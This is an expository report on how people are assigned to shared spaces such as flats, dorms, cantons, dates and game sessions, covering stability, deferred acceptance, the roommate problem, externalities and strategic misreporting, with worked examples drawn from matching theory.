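# How AI Systems Should Assign People to Shared Spaces: Stability, Exit, Externalities and Strategic Reporting

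## The assignment problem and its four questions

An assignment problem arises when someone must decide which people go to which places, teams or partners. Economists and computer scientists have studied such problems mathematically since the early 1960s, often for matching students with colleges or doctors with hospitals. Software now makes or recommends many of these decisions, including some about whom people live with, play with or date.

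Switzerland uses placement to decide where refugees live. Between 2020 and 2023, its State Secretariat for Migration tested GeoMatch, a program that predicted how much of the next three years a refugee would spend in work if placed in each of the 26 cantons. The program recommended a canton for each family to maximize total employment within fixed quotas. Placement officers could override the recommendation, but the family's wishes did not count outside narrow legal exceptions such as close family ties or health needs (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*).

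The dating app Tinder's Chemistry feature replaces the usual endless queue of profiles with a daily batch of suggested people. It reached users in the United States and Canada in March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout*. In the online shooting game ARC Raiders, players meet strangers who may help or attack them, and the studio groups players into sessions partly by how they treated others in earlier rounds. ARC Raiders' *Notes on The Matchmaking System* (2026) describes a continuous scale from cooperative to combative. Players are more likely to meet others near them on this scale. The studio has not published how it calculates a player's position, so it is unclear how much machine learning the system uses.

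In all three cases, people are assigned to a shared environment, meaning one whose quality for each person depends on who else is in it. A canton, a date and a game session all fit this definition, but a parking space does not, because it is the same whoever parks beside it. The assigner is whoever or whatever decides who goes where, which may be an official, an algorithm, or both, as in Switzerland. GeoMatch scored families on characteristics such as age, nationality and native language, but not on who their neighbours would be. Neighbours affected the assignment through the quotas, which kept several nationality groups balanced across the cantons.

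Gan, Li and Li (2023), in *Your College Dorm and Dormmates*, put place and company into one formula. The utility of student *i* in an assignment *X* is

*uᵢ(X) = vᵢ(X) + eᵢ(X)*,

where *vᵢ(X)* is the value she puts on her dorm and *eᵢ(X)* is the sum of the values she puts on each person who shares it. Suppose she values the north dorm at 2, the south dorm at 1 and each friend at 1. The north dorm without friends gives her 2, and the south dorm with two friends gives her 3. If one friend moves out, the south dorm drops to 2, although nothing about the building has changed. With one person per room and no value on company, the model reduces to the ordinary problem of handing out goods. If only company matters, it becomes a hedonic game, a model in which each person cares only about who is in their own group.

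### The basic terms

A preference ranking is a person's list of the options from best to worst. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013), a reprint of the 1962 article that laid the foundations of the theory, lets applicants leave out any college they would never accept and rules out ties for convenience. Producing such a ranking is hard for people who know little about their options. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2019), which proposes a way to place refugees and schoolchildren, lets a family rank the places it has views about and treat the rest as equally bad. An assignment, or matching, determines where or with whom each person is placed, within the capacity of each place.

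Gale and Shapley called an assignment unstable if a college and an applicant could both benefit by upsetting it together. They also described a roommate problem, in which people are paired with each other. A pairing is unstable if two students who do not share a room prefer each other to their roommates. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the background paper to Alvin Roth and Lloyd Shapley's economics prize that year, extends the idea to groups of any size. A blocking group is a set of people who would all rather be with each other than where the assigner put them, and who can bring this about with what they control. Two people who want to share a flat are not a blocking group if neither has a spare bed. A single person can be a blocking group if she would rather be alone than accept her placement. An assignment is stable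 if it has no blocking group.

In 2018 the dating app Hinge introduced a daily match suggestion. Engadget's *Hinge uses AI to suggest a 'most compatible' date every day* (2018) reports that the feature combined machine learning with Gale and Shapley's algorithm for finding stable pairs.

Stability is a property of an assignment. Strategy-proofness is a property of the procedure that produces it: nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In the notation of Acharya and colleagues, *φ* is the procedure, ≽ is the list of everyone's true rankings, and ≽′ᵢ is any false ranking that person *i* might submit. Strategy-proofness requires

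*φ(≽)(i) ≽ᵢ φ(≽′ᵢ, ≽₋ᵢ)(i)*.

The left side is the place *i* gets by telling the truth, and the right side is the place *i* gets by lying while everyone else's report stays the same. The left side must be at least as good according to *i*'s true ranking.

An externality is an effect of one person's placement or move on people who did not agree to it. Gan and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean the value a person gets from the people who share her dorm. A peer effect is a change in a person's outcomes, such as grades or employment, caused by the people they are grouped with. What people enjoy can differ from what helps them. For example, a student may be very fond of a roommate who distracts her from her work.

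An exit right is permission to leave, and an exit cost is what a person loses by using it. Both models and institutions differ in how freely they let people leave. In models called group activity selection games, anyone can leave and be alone, but Gan and colleagues exclude that option from their dorm model. Swiss law restricts refugees' moves between cantons, whereas a Tinder user who dislikes a suggestion can ignore it.

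### What people say, what they do, and what someone else wants for them

An assigner needs information about people, and which information it uses can matter as much as which algorithm it uses.

Stated preferences are what people say they want. They tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, according to a summary of the economic literature in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper about language models. They also depend on what people know. A family ranking cities it has never seen has to predict how it would feel about them, which is harder than reporting on a city it has lived in. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of film ratings, makes the same distinction between forecasts about a specific unseen item and reports of general taste or past experience. It adds that recommender systems ask people what they like mainly when they join, and otherwise infer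 it.

Preferences inferred from people's choices are called revealed preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the risk of relying on them with a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes it again, then goes home wishing he had eaten less. Choices also depend on the options people had. Still, behaviour is sometimes the only evidence available. Acharya and colleagues found no data on where refugees in the United States wanted to live, so they trained a model on who had moved away from which city. They then ranked cities for each new family, starting with the one it seemed least likely to leave. They concede that this ranking may differ from the one a family would write on a form, but argue that moving is informative because it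 is costly. The argument is weaker where moving is forbidden, because the data can't distinguish people who would like to leave from people who are content.

Many systems mix these inputs. Hinge combines the preferences its users enter with their activity on the app. ARC Raiders, by contrast, bases matchmaking on players' conduct and does not use its end-of-round survey.

A predicted outcome is different in kind, because someone other than the person being placed chooses what to predict. The Swiss agency chose the share of months spent in work, and a school board might choose test scores. Governments have reasons for doing this. They want refugees to support themselves, and Acharya and colleagues report that officials fear an uneven spread across regions if refugees choose freely. But an accurate prediction can still concern something the family ranks low, and it leaves out anything the family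 knows about itself that is not in the records.

An invented case shows how much the three can differ. Ana, Ben and Chloe need housing, and a housing office has two identical flats with two beds each, so one of them will live alone. Each would rather share with either of the others than live alone. Ana would prefer to share with Ben, while Ben and Chloe would each prefer to share with Ana. The office has also recorded how many hours each pair spent together during a month in a hostel, and has a model that predicts each person's chance of having a job in a year's time.

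| Who shares a flat | Stated rank of the result (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Hours the pair spent together | Predicted chance of a job (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 50%, 40%, 30% | 40% |
| Ana and Chloe | 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 50%, 35%, 50% | 45% |
| Ben and Chloe | 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 45%, 60%, 60% | 55% |

If the office goes by what people say, it pairs Ana with Ben, since each is the other's first choice. If it goes by how they behave, it pairs Ana with Chloe. If it wants as many people as possible in work, it pairs Ben with Chloe, perhaps because Ben speaks the local language and Chloe has a car. These answers can differ even if the data are correct. Ana may like talking to Chloe over dinner but not want to share a kitchen with her, or she may have named Ben out of politeness, and eleven hours in a hostel are not enough to tell which is true.

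The office could also compromise. In a procedure by Acharya and colleagues, a planner sets a minimum for the average predicted outcome, then gives people, one by one, their highest-ranked available option that still allows the minimum to be met. The procedure assigns people to locations, and its guarantees may not hold when people care about who they live with, but the office could still use the same approach. A minimum of 45% rules out pairing Ana with Ben. If Ana or Ben then chooses first, that person lives with Chloe.

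### Four questions and how they interact

Four questions apply to any person or system that assigns people to shared spaces. Will people want to break the assignment? Can they leave? How do they affect the people around them? Can they gain by misreporting what they want? The answer to one question often changes the answer to another.

Suppose the office pairs Ben with Chloe to maximize employment. Ana and Ben are now a blocking group, because each ranks the other first and Ana has a spare bed. If they are free to move, the plan will probably not last long, so free exit limits what an assigner can impose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same problem in the American market for new doctors, where a doctor unhappy with an unstable match could contact the hospitals she preferred.

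Ben's departure leaves Chloe alone, which is her last choice, and by the office's model it cuts her chance of a job from 60% to 30%. She had no say in it. The new assignment, Ana with Ben, is stable, and Chloe's loss doesn't count against its stability because the test for a blocking group covers only the people in the group.

The office could protect Chloe by forbidding moves or making them expensive. But that would keep Ben in a flat for her benefit, and the office would no longer learn from his leaving that something was wrong. An assignment that nobody leaves may be stable or just hard to leave, so the office cannot judge stability from the number of departures alone.

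Misreporting complicates assignment. Gale and Shapley observed that an applicant may fear, perhaps with reason, that telling a college it is his third choice will hurt his chances there. An assigner that uses misreported rankings may produce an assignment that is stable under those rankings but not under people's true preferences. People can also manipulate observed behaviour. If Ana learns that the office counts hours spent together, she can cut her hours with Chloe to 2 and raise those with Ben to 6, and the office will give her the flatmate she wanted. Predictions from official records are harder to manipulate, though a person who knows what goes into the model could still misreport anything she declares about herself.

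Even honest reports can leave other people worse off. Hinge lets users mark some preferences as dealbreakers, which hide people from each other, and charges for additional preference settings. It argues that if everyone could set unlimited dealbreakers, everyone's pool of possible partners would shrink. Hinge has a commercial interest in that argument, but the effect is real, because a filter that one person sets also removes her from the pool of everyone it excludes.

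### What each kind of evidence can contribute

A proof can establish whether a stable assignment exists, or whether a procedure is strategy-proof, for all preferences that satisfy certain assumptions. Researchers need evidence to tell whether real people's preferences satisfy them. In the laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs, so they know what each participant has reason to want and can see who misreports. Field researchers rarely have that advantage, but the stakes they observe are much larger.

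Residential data record moves that people paid for and had to live with. These data are hard to interpret because a family that stays put may like the neighbourhood or may be unable to afford another. The history of communes and other intentional communities, whose members chose to live together under common rules, provides rarer evidence, from decades of experience with the right to leave. But those members selected themselves, and a community that failed within a year may have left few records.

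The main obstacle to measuring peer effects is sorting, in which similar people end up together. If hard-working students room with other hard-working students, it is hard to tell how much their roommates contributed to their good grades. In controlled experiments, planners avoid this problem by assigning people to groups, ideally partly at random. Dating platforms offer far larger samples and real choices, but their data have a gap that *You Know What You Will Like* describes in film ratings, which come mostly from viewers who chose the film because they expected to enjoy it.

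Most published estimates of the effects of AI placement come from backtests, which apply an algorithm to old cases and calculate what it would have achieved. Bansak and colleagues point out that a backtest cannot fully account for staff who depart from recommendations, refugees who displace other workers, or a labour market that changes after the model is trained. A randomized trial can capture some of these effects. The Swiss trial measured employment, however, so it provides more direct evidence about predicted outcomes than about whether families wanted to be where they were sent.

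Company data cover systems that outsiders cannot otherwise observe, at a scale no experiment matches. But the companies decide what to release, and some have reasons to withhold information. The makers of ARC Raiders, for example, deliberately leave parts of their matchmaking unexplained because they consider surprise part of the game's appeal.

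## Theory: when a stable assignment exists

A stable assignment is one that nobody will break. Whether one exists depends largely on who can share with whom. If people fall into two sides, such as lodgers and hosts, and care only about their own partner on the other side, a stable assignment always exists. If anyone can share with anyone, there may be none. With groups larger than two, it can be very hard even to find out whether one exists.

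### Two sides: deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley proved the two-sided result with a procedure called deferred acceptance. One side makes proposals. Each person on the other side holds the best proposal so far without committing to it, and the procedure ends when nobody has a proposal left to make.

Suppose Eva, Finn and Gita each need a room, and three hosts, Park, Quinn and Reyes, have one room each. All six would rather have any match than none.

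| Lodger | Ranking of hosts | Host | Ranking of lodgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Park, Quinn, Reyes | Park | Gita, Finn, Eva |
| Finn | Park, Reyes, Quinn | Quinn | Eva, Gita, Finn |
| Gita | Quinn, Park, Reyes | Reyes | Eva, Finn, Gita |

1. Eva and Finn propose to Park, and Gita proposes to Quinn. Park holds Finn and rejects Eva. Quinn holds Gita.
2. Eva proposes to Quinn, who prefers her to Gita and rejects Gita.
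3. Gita proposes to Park, who prefers her to Finn and rejects Finn.
4. Finn proposes to Reyes, who has had no other proposal. Every host now holds someone, so the procedure ends.

Eva lives with Quinn, Gita with Park and Finn with Reyes. If hosts had to commit in the first round instead of deferring their decisions, Park would keep Finn, Quinn would keep Gita, and Eva would end up with Reyes. That assignment would not last, because Eva and Quinn would both rather live with each other.

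Deferred acceptance always ends in a stable matching. If it places Finn with Reyes when he would rather live with Park, he must have already asked Park, because lodgers propose in order of preference. Park must then have rejected him for someone Park preferred. Hosts only replace a lodger with one they like better, so Park still prefers the current lodger to Finn. The same reasoning applies to every lodger and host, so no pair can block the matching. The procedure must also end, because no lodger proposes to the same host twice. With *n* people on each side, it takes at most *n*² − 2*n* + 2 rounds. For four a side the limit is ten, and Gale and Shapley give an example that needs all ten.

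The method extends to colleges with many places. A college with *q* places keeps its best *q* applicants on a waiting list and rejects the rest. But the proof assumes that applicants care only about which college they attend, not who else goes there, and this is often false in a shared environment.

Several stable matchings can exist, and which side proposes can determine which one people get. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, three men each rank a different woman first, and each of those women ranks that man last. If the men propose, every man gets his first choice and every woman her last. If the women propose, the reverse happens. A third stable matching gives all six their second choice.

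In general, deferred acceptance gives every proposer a place he likes at least as much as the one he would get in any other stable matching. This is because he is never rejected from a place that a stable matching could have given him. A college rejects an applicant only when it has filled its places with people it prefers, each of whom likes it better than any other college she could get in a stable matching. Giving the rejected applicant one of those places would push one of them to a college she likes less. She and the first college would then prefer each other to their assigned matches, so the matching would be unstable. Proposers also can't gain by misreporting their rankings, though those they propose to sometimes can. An assigner who uses deferred acceptance therefore still has to decide which side to favour by letting it propose.

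### One pool: the roommate problem

A stable assignment is no longer guaranteed when everyone is in the same pool, as with flatmates, or with gay men on a dating app. Suppose four people must share two double rooms. A ranks B first, then C, then D. B ranks C first, then A, then D. C ranks A first, then B, then D. D's ranking makes no difference. There are three ways to pair them.

| Pairing | Who breaks it | Why |
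|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | B and C | B prefers C to A, and C prefers B to D |
| AC and BD | A and B | A prefers B to C, and B prefers A to D |
| AD and BC | A and C | A prefers C to D, and C prefers A to B |

Whoever has to live with D wants to leave, and one of the other two is always willing to take that person in. If they act on every such chance, B leaves A for C, then C leaves B for A, and then A leaves C for B, which brings back the first pairing. Better software would not help a housing office find a stable pairing for these four people, because none exists.

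*An Efficient Algorithm for the “Stable Roommates” Problem* (Irving, 1985) gives a method for determining whether a stable pairing exists for any even number of people with complete rankings, and for finding one if it does. The number of steps grows no faster than the square of the number of people. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had suggested that the problem might be NP-complete, which would have placed it among a large class of problems with no known fast general method.

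In the first phase, each person proposes to others in order of preference and holds the best proposal they receive. Irving proved that once one person has rejected another, the two cannot be together in any stable pairing. In the example above, A proposes to B, B to C and C to A, and each holds the proposal they receive. D then proposes to all three, and they all reject D. Since D has no possible partner, no stable pairing exists.

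If everyone finishes this phase holding a proposal, each has a shortened list of possible partners. When every list has one name, those pairs are stable. Otherwise, a second phase looks for a cycle in which each person's second remaining choice is the next person's first. In one of Irving's examples, person 3's first choice is 5 and second is 2, while person 4's first is 2 and second is 5. The algorithm makes 5 reject 3 and 2 reject 4, so 3 ends up with 2 and 4 with 5. This step never eliminates the last stable pairing, because if one stable pairing gives everyone in the cycle their first remaining choice, another gives them their second. If the reductions empty anyone's list, there is no stable pairing. That happens in another of his examples, where the first phase leaves two separate trios with the same circular preferences as A, B and C.

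Irving also ran the method on random rankings. A stable pairing existed in 96.1% of 1,000 cases with four people, in 81.5% of 1,000 cases with twenty, and in 69% of 200 cases with ninety. Real people don't rank each other at random, however, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a housing office would find that no stable pairing exists.

*A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of a Complete Stable Matching* (Tan, 1991) shows that a stable assignment exists exactly when people's preferences don't contain a particular kind of cycle with an odd number of people, like the one among A, B and C. No such cycle can arise if everyone ranks potential roommates in the same order. The stable assignment then pairs the two most popular people, then the next two, and so on, which leaves the least popular people with each other.

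### Larger groups

Many shared environments hold more than two people. They can be modelled as hedonic games if people care only about their own group. Stability in these games has several definitions, which differ in who may move and who can object.

| Type of stability | Moves that would break the assignment | Who can veto a move |
|---|---|---|
| Core stability | Any set of people form a new group that they all prefer | Nobody outside the new group |
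| Nash stability | One person joins another group, or leaves to be alone | Nobody |
| Individual stability | One person joins another group, or leaves to be alone | Members of the group she joins |
| Contractual individual stability | One person joins another group, or leaves to be alone | Members of the group she joins and of the group she leaves |

In this report, "stable" usually means core stable. The other definitions resemble familiar housing rules. A hostel that takes anyone with a booking has free entry, a shared house that votes on newcomers has a veto on entry, and a joint lease can give flatmates a veto on departure.

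Take A, B and C again, without D, and suppose that each would rather live alone than with both of the others. If A and B live together, B wants to leave for C, who would rather live with B than alone. Then C leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B. No arrangement is stable under any of the first three definitions. But if A can refuse to release B, the pair AB is stable, even though B still wants to leave. A contractually individually stable assignment always exists, because every move the rule allows makes the mover better off and nobody else worse off, and such moves eventually run out.

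If nobody can veto a departure, whether a stable assignment exists depends on people's preferences. *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) gives two conditions that each guarantee a core-stable assignment. The simpler one requires every subset of the population to contain a group that all its members like best among the groups they could form within that subset. The assigner can then form that group, set its members aside and repeat with everyone else. Nobody in the first group wants to leave, so nobody in the second can recruit them, and so on. If people can form groups of any size, this works whenever they agree on who is good company and want only the best company, but it can fail when preferences form a cycle.

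A year later, the economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson showed that Nash stability is always possible when preferences are additive and symmetric. Additive means that, as with company in Gan and colleagues' dorm model, a person's payoff from a group is the sum of the values she puts on its other members. Symmetric means that any two people value each other equally: if *vᵢⱼ* is the value *i* puts on *j*, then *vᵢⱼ = vⱼᵢ*. The proof uses a single number, called a potential, which adds up the value of every pair who share a group:

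*Φ = Σ vᵢⱼ*, summed over all pairs *i, j* in the same group.

Suppose someone leaves a group where her ties are worth 3 for one where they are worth 5. She gains 2, and so does the potential, because it falls by 3 for her old ties, rises by 5 for her new ones, and no other pair has changed. Every move that benefits the mover therefore raises the potential. There are only finitely many ways to divide people into groups, so these moves must eventually end. At that point no one gains by moving, and the assignment is Nash stable.

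This argument requires symmetry. If X wants to live with Y but Y wants to live alone, X moves in, Y moves out, X follows, and so on without end. The proof also assumes that every group has room, and it covers only moves by one person at a time. Sönmez and colleagues found that additive preferences don't guarantee core stability, even with further strong conditions.

In 2012 Marek Pycia found a condition for stability, called pairwise alignment, that does not require anyone's payoffs to add up. Preferences are pairwise aligned if any two people rank the groups that contain them both in the same way. If Ana and Ben are deciding whether Chloe should join them, for example, either both want her or neither does. Pycia proved that in settings where larger groups are possible and preferences can vary widely, a core-stable assignment exists in every case if and only if preferences are always aligned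 in this way. The condition doesn't help with the roommate problem, where it always holds because two people have only one possible group in common. Pycia and Yenmez (2022), in *Matching with Externalities*, note that alignment generally fails when one person pays another, because the payer wants a lower price and the recipient a higher one. Flatmates who bargain over rent could have this problem even if they like each other equally.

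When none of these conditions holds, an assigner may have to search for a stable assignment, and twenty people can form groups in more than 51 trillion ways. Even checking one proposed assignment for core stability can be hard, since thirty people could form over a billion groups, any of which might block it. Coralio Ballester proved in 2004 that deciding whether a core-stable, Nash-stable or individually stable assignment exists is NP-complete when each person lists the groups she would accept. The search can be hard even where the potential argument applies. In 2010 Martin Gairing and Rahul Savani showed that finding a Nash-stable assignment with symmetric additive preferences is as hard as any problem in a broad class of local searches for which no fast general method is known.

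These results concern the worst case. Software may do well on small populations or on preferences with a helpful structure, and it can often find an assignment that few people want to leave. But in general, it can't be guaranteed to quickly find a stable assignment or prove that none exists.

### Stability against total welfare

A stable assignment can be much worse for people as a whole than an unstable one. Suppose A, B, C and D share two double rooms, and roommates get equal payoffs: 10 each for AB, 9 each for AC or BD, 1 each for CD and 0 for any other pair.

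| Assignment | A | B | C | D | Total | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC and BD | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 | No |
| AB and CD | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 22 | Yes |
| AD and BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Pairing A with C and B with D gives the highest total payoff. But A and B would each gain 1 by moving in together, which would cause C and D to lose 8 each and lower the total by 14. The new assignment is stable because A and B each have the partner they like best, and C and D have no other available partner.

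The potential argument does not rule this out, even though these payoffs are also symmetric, because its proof assumes that a newcomer can join a group without displacing anyone. Here capacity is limited, so A can move in with B only if D moves out. A move can also harm others when there is spare capacity. Suppose two friends value each other's company at 1 each, and one of them would enjoy a different dorm 1.5 more than the one they share. If she moves to a spare bed there, she gains 0.5 and her friend loses 1.

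When people can only form pairs and both members get the same non-negative payoff, a stable assignment achieves at least half of the best possible total. For each pair in the best assignment, at least one member must be in a pair in the stable assignment with at least as high a payoff, because otherwise both would gain by leaving to be together. Each pair in the stable assignment has two members, so it can meet this condition for at most two pairs in the best assignment. The best total is therefore at most twice the stable one. If payoffs within a pair can differ, this guarantee fails. For example, C might get 1,000 from living with A, but A would still leave C for a gain of 1.

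An assigner could protect the better outcome by imposing a modest exit penalty, among other ways. If moving lowers each person's payoff by 2, A and B will not leave AC and BD to gain 1. They would still leave AD and BC to move in together, because that gains them 10 each. A small penalty can therefore deter moves with small gains while allowing those with large ones. But the assigner would have to know roughly how large the gains are, and the same penalty may be trivial for one person and prohibitive for another.

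Payment is another possibility. If payoffs are in money and C pays A 1 while D pays B 1, then A and B each have 10 and no longer gain by leaving. C and D keep 8 each, more than the 1 they would get together. Everyone remains free to leave, but C and D must pay for company that A and B already enjoy, and some assigners could not allow such payments.

A binding agreement would also keep the assignment stable. Doe (2025), in *Essays in Matching Theory*, studied two-sided markets in which some people have already committed to each other, such as athletes under contract to teams. In Doe's model, a group can break an assignment only if no member is bound to someone outside the group. If A is bound to C, and B to D, then A and B can't leave without C and D, who would refuse, so the assignment AC and BD survives.

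### When people care about other groups

So far, we have assumed that people care only about their own group. Often they also care about the groups around them, such as the family next door or the other teams in a game. When they do, there may be no stable assignment, even in a two-sided market.

Suppose Eva and Finn each need a room, and each of two streets has two hosts with one room each. The hosts will take anyone. Eva wants to live on the same street as Finn, but he wants to live on a different street from her. If they are on the same street, Finn moves, and if they are on different streets, Eva does. No assignment is stable, even though they never share a home and neither cares which host they have.

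This example assumes that when Finn considers moving, he expects Eva to stay where she is. In 1996 the economists Hiroo Sasaki and Manabu Toda studied people who consider how others might respond. They showed that stable matchings need not exist with externalities, and proposed a weaker definition of stability, in which a pair breaks a matching only if both would gain however everyone else rearranged themselves. A matching that is stable in this sense always exists. Fisher and Hafalir (2016), in *Matching with Aggregate Externalities*, explain that the guarantee requires this extreme caution. If people use a fixed rule to exclude some reactions in advance, a stable matching may again not exist.

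But a definition that assumes people are this cautious may count almost any assignment as stable. Finn never moves because he can never be sure that Eva will not follow him. Every assignment that houses them both therefore counts as stable, though a real person in Finn's position might well risk moving.

Fisher and Hafalir avoid having to predict reactions by studying cases where one person's move barely changes the externality. Their example is Abby, a mother who is considering a job in Flagstaff, Arizona, and cares about its schools. In a town of 70,500 workers, her own taxes would hardly affect the schools, so she can treat their quality as fixed. Fisher and Hafalir prove that if each person's effect on the externality is small enough compared with how much people care about their partners, the stable matchings are the same whether or not people take that effect into account. The existence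 of a stable matching requires further conditions, for example that people become less inclined to leave town as more of its residents find work. This reasoning suits a canton, or the choice among towns in Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, better than a flat, where one arrival can greatly change the externality.

Pycia and Yenmez keep the ordinary definition of stability and ask which kinds of externality are compatible with it. Their model covers two-sided markets, and their condition, substitutability, concerns the offers that a person rejects. Let *rᵢ(X | μ)* be the offers that person *i* rejects from a set *X* when others on her side have the matches *μ*. The condition requires

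*rᵢ(X′ | μ′) ⊇ rᵢ(X | μ)*

whenever *X′* contains all the offers in *X*, and *μ′* reflects market conditions at least as good as *μ* for the others on her side. In words, anything she rejects now she must still reject if she gets more offers or if the others do better.

They illustrate it with couples who pool their income and look for work in the same area. Suppose the second earner takes a job only if the extra income raises the couple's utility by at least the burden of working. If utility is the square root of income, the burden is 10 and the partner earns 900, the job must pay at least 700, since √1,600 − √900 = 10. If the partner earns 1,600, the job must pay at least 900. The second earner becomes choosier as the partner earns more, as the condition requires. The condition might fail if the couple could work in different cities, because one partner's good job in a distant city could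 make the other accept an offer there that they would otherwise refuse.

When substitutability holds on both sides, a version of deferred acceptance finds a stable matching. It must track open offers and each person's beliefs about everyone else's matches. A preliminary phase chooses the starting beliefs so that nobody later wants to go back to an offer they rejected, and the procedure continues until the offers and beliefs stop changing. Pycia and Yenmez also prove that substitutability is necessary, in the sense that no broader class of choice behaviour would guarantee stability.

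They call the part of the condition on externalities "a strong requirement", and it is especially strong for shared spaces. Friends who want to live near each other violate it, because one of them would refuse a room but want it once the other finds a place nearby. Eva also violates it, because she would follow Finn to a street she had just turned down. Wanting to be near particular people is a common reason to care about neighbours, and this theorem does not cover it.

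### Restoring stability by forbidding pairs

When no stable assignment exists, an assigner can still forbid some pairs from sharing. Herings and Zhou (2026), in *Semi-stability in Roommate Problems*, propose using as few restrictions as possible. An assignment is semi-stable if it becomes stable once the assigner forbids certain pairs, and if forbidding only some of those pairs would never be enough for a stable assignment to exist.

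A semi-stable assignment always exists. If the assigner forbids every pair, everyone lives alone, and nobody can break that arrangement. The assigner can then lift restrictions until lifting any more would make stability impossible. If a stable assignment exists, the assigner needs no restrictions, and the semi-stable assignments are exactly the stable ones. When rankings have no ties, every semi-stable assignment is also Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

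In the roommate problem with A, B, C and D, forbidding B and C from sharing makes AB and CD stable, because A gets their first choice and B can't do better than A. Forbidding AB makes AC and BD stable, and forbidding AC makes AD and BC stable. All three pairings are semi-stable, and each requires forbidding only one pair. The choice of ban determines who has to live with D, but the theory provides no basis for choosing one ban over another.

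A minimal set of restrictions also need not be the smallest one. In a seven-person example from Herings and Zhou, one semi-stable assignment forbids two pairs and leaves one person alone, while another forbids one pair and leaves three people alone. An assigner who wants the fewest restrictions would choose the second, while one who wants to house people together would choose the first. No one yet knows how hard it is to compute a semi-stable assignment, so the proposal still lacks a fast method for large populations.

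*Unilateral stability in matching problems* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) also uses restrictions, but in its model one person can destabilise a matching just by approaching someone else's partner, because the approach causes resentment even if it fails. Its "taboo equilibrium" allows as many pairs as possible, provided that everyone already has their favourite partner among those allowed to them. This can require far more bans. If the two sides agree on who is most desirable, pairing the best with the best is already stable in Gale and Shapley's sense, but the taboo equilibrium has to forbid every other match to stop anyone from trying for someone better.

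Semi-stability addresses endless moving, not harm to others, so it would not help in the example where A and B leave C and D. A stable assignment exists there, with a total of 22, so the theory gives no reason to forbid the pair AB, even though forbidding it would raise the total to 36. The restrictions also keep apart people who want to share with each other, so they work only if the assigner can enforce them. Herings and Zhou suggest a possible application in the US Army's battle buddy system, which pairs soldiers who live, train and deploy together. An army can enforce such a ban, but a housing office probably can't if its tenants can rent elsewhere.

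### What theorems cannot say about real preferences

Gale and Shapley wrote that their marriage problem belonged to a world of "mathematical make-believe", though they thought some of the ideas might be useful in college admissions. We need data to know how often real roommates have circular preferences, and small errors in measuring preferences can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a stable pairing exists. If C in the roommate problem actually prefers B to A, then B and C are each other's first choice, and pairing B with C and A with D is stable. An office that recorded C's top two choices in the wrong order would conclude that no stable pairing exists.

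Software that estimates preferences from behaviour can make the same kind of error. The guarantee of deferred acceptance also does not apply to systems with a different objective, such as GeoMatch, so the theory does not imply that refugees would have wanted to stay where GeoMatch recommended.

Most of the models also assume that people know their own preferences and that these preferences don't change. Flatmates who ranked each other after one conversation may rank each other differently after a month of living together, so an assignment that was stable when they moved in may become unstable.

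Finally, in most of these models, people leave for any gain, however small, and those who would gain by leaving together can find each other. In practice, B may not know that C would welcome a move, or may not think a slightly better flatmate is worth the effort of moving. An unstable assignment can therefore last for years. Researchers have to observe people's choices to learn how much they would give up for different neighbours, and how often they act on those preferences.

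## Theory and laboratory evidence: whether people report what they want

The results on stable assignments start from people's true rankings, but an assigner only has the rankings people submit. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no two-sided procedure can always produce a stable assignment and also ensure that no one ever gains by misreporting their ranking.

### How a false ranking pays

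Two men and two women are enough to show the problem.

| Person | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | w₁ | w₂ |
| m₂ | w₂ | w₁ |
| w₁ | m₂ | m₁ |
| w₂ | m₁ | m₂ |

If the men propose under deferred acceptance, m₁ proposes to w₁ and m₂ proposes to w₂. Each woman has one proposal, so the procedure ends with both women matched to their second choice. Now suppose w₁ falsely reports that she would rather stay single than accept m₁.

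1. m₁ proposes to w₁, who rejects him. m₂ proposes to w₂, who holds him.
2. m₁ proposes to w₂, who prefers him to m₂ and rejects m₂.
3. m₂ proposes to w₁, who accepts him.

Both women now have their first choice, although w₂ reported honestly, and both men have their second. Letting the women propose does not solve the problem, because m₁ could then gain by calling w₂ unacceptable. Only two matchings are stable under the true rankings, so any stable procedure must produce one of them, and in either case someone can force the other matching by shortening their list. Roth's own example has three people on each side because nobody in his basic model can refuse a partner.

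The matching that w₁ obtains by lying is stable under everyone's true preferences, so no one has a reason to break the assignment. Her lie transfers the advantage of proposing from the men to the women. Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings*, show that if people behave strategically but are no more dishonest than they need to be, every equilibrium when men propose gives the matching that is best for women. An assigner who lets lodgers propose in order to favour them could therefore end up favouring hosts. But to lie successfully, the hosts would need to know a lot about other people's rankings. If m₂ had found w₁ unacceptable, for example, her lie would have left her single.

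Lester Dubins and David Freedman, and independently Roth, proved that the proposing side cannot gain by lying. Roth's proof works backwards from the end of the procedure. He first shows that if a man lies and does at least as well as he would by being honest, no other man does worse, so nobody has to go further down his list than before. In the honest run, the woman who received the final proposal had received no others, since otherwise the procedure would have continued. No new man proposes to her when the man lies, so she gets the same partner. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the one at which the liar found his partner, so he gets the same partner too.

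This result means that one person cannot benefit himself by lying, but he may still be able to help others. In another of Roth's examples, one man's false ranking leaves his own match unchanged and gives the two other men better partners. Friends who apply for housing together might well do this for each other.

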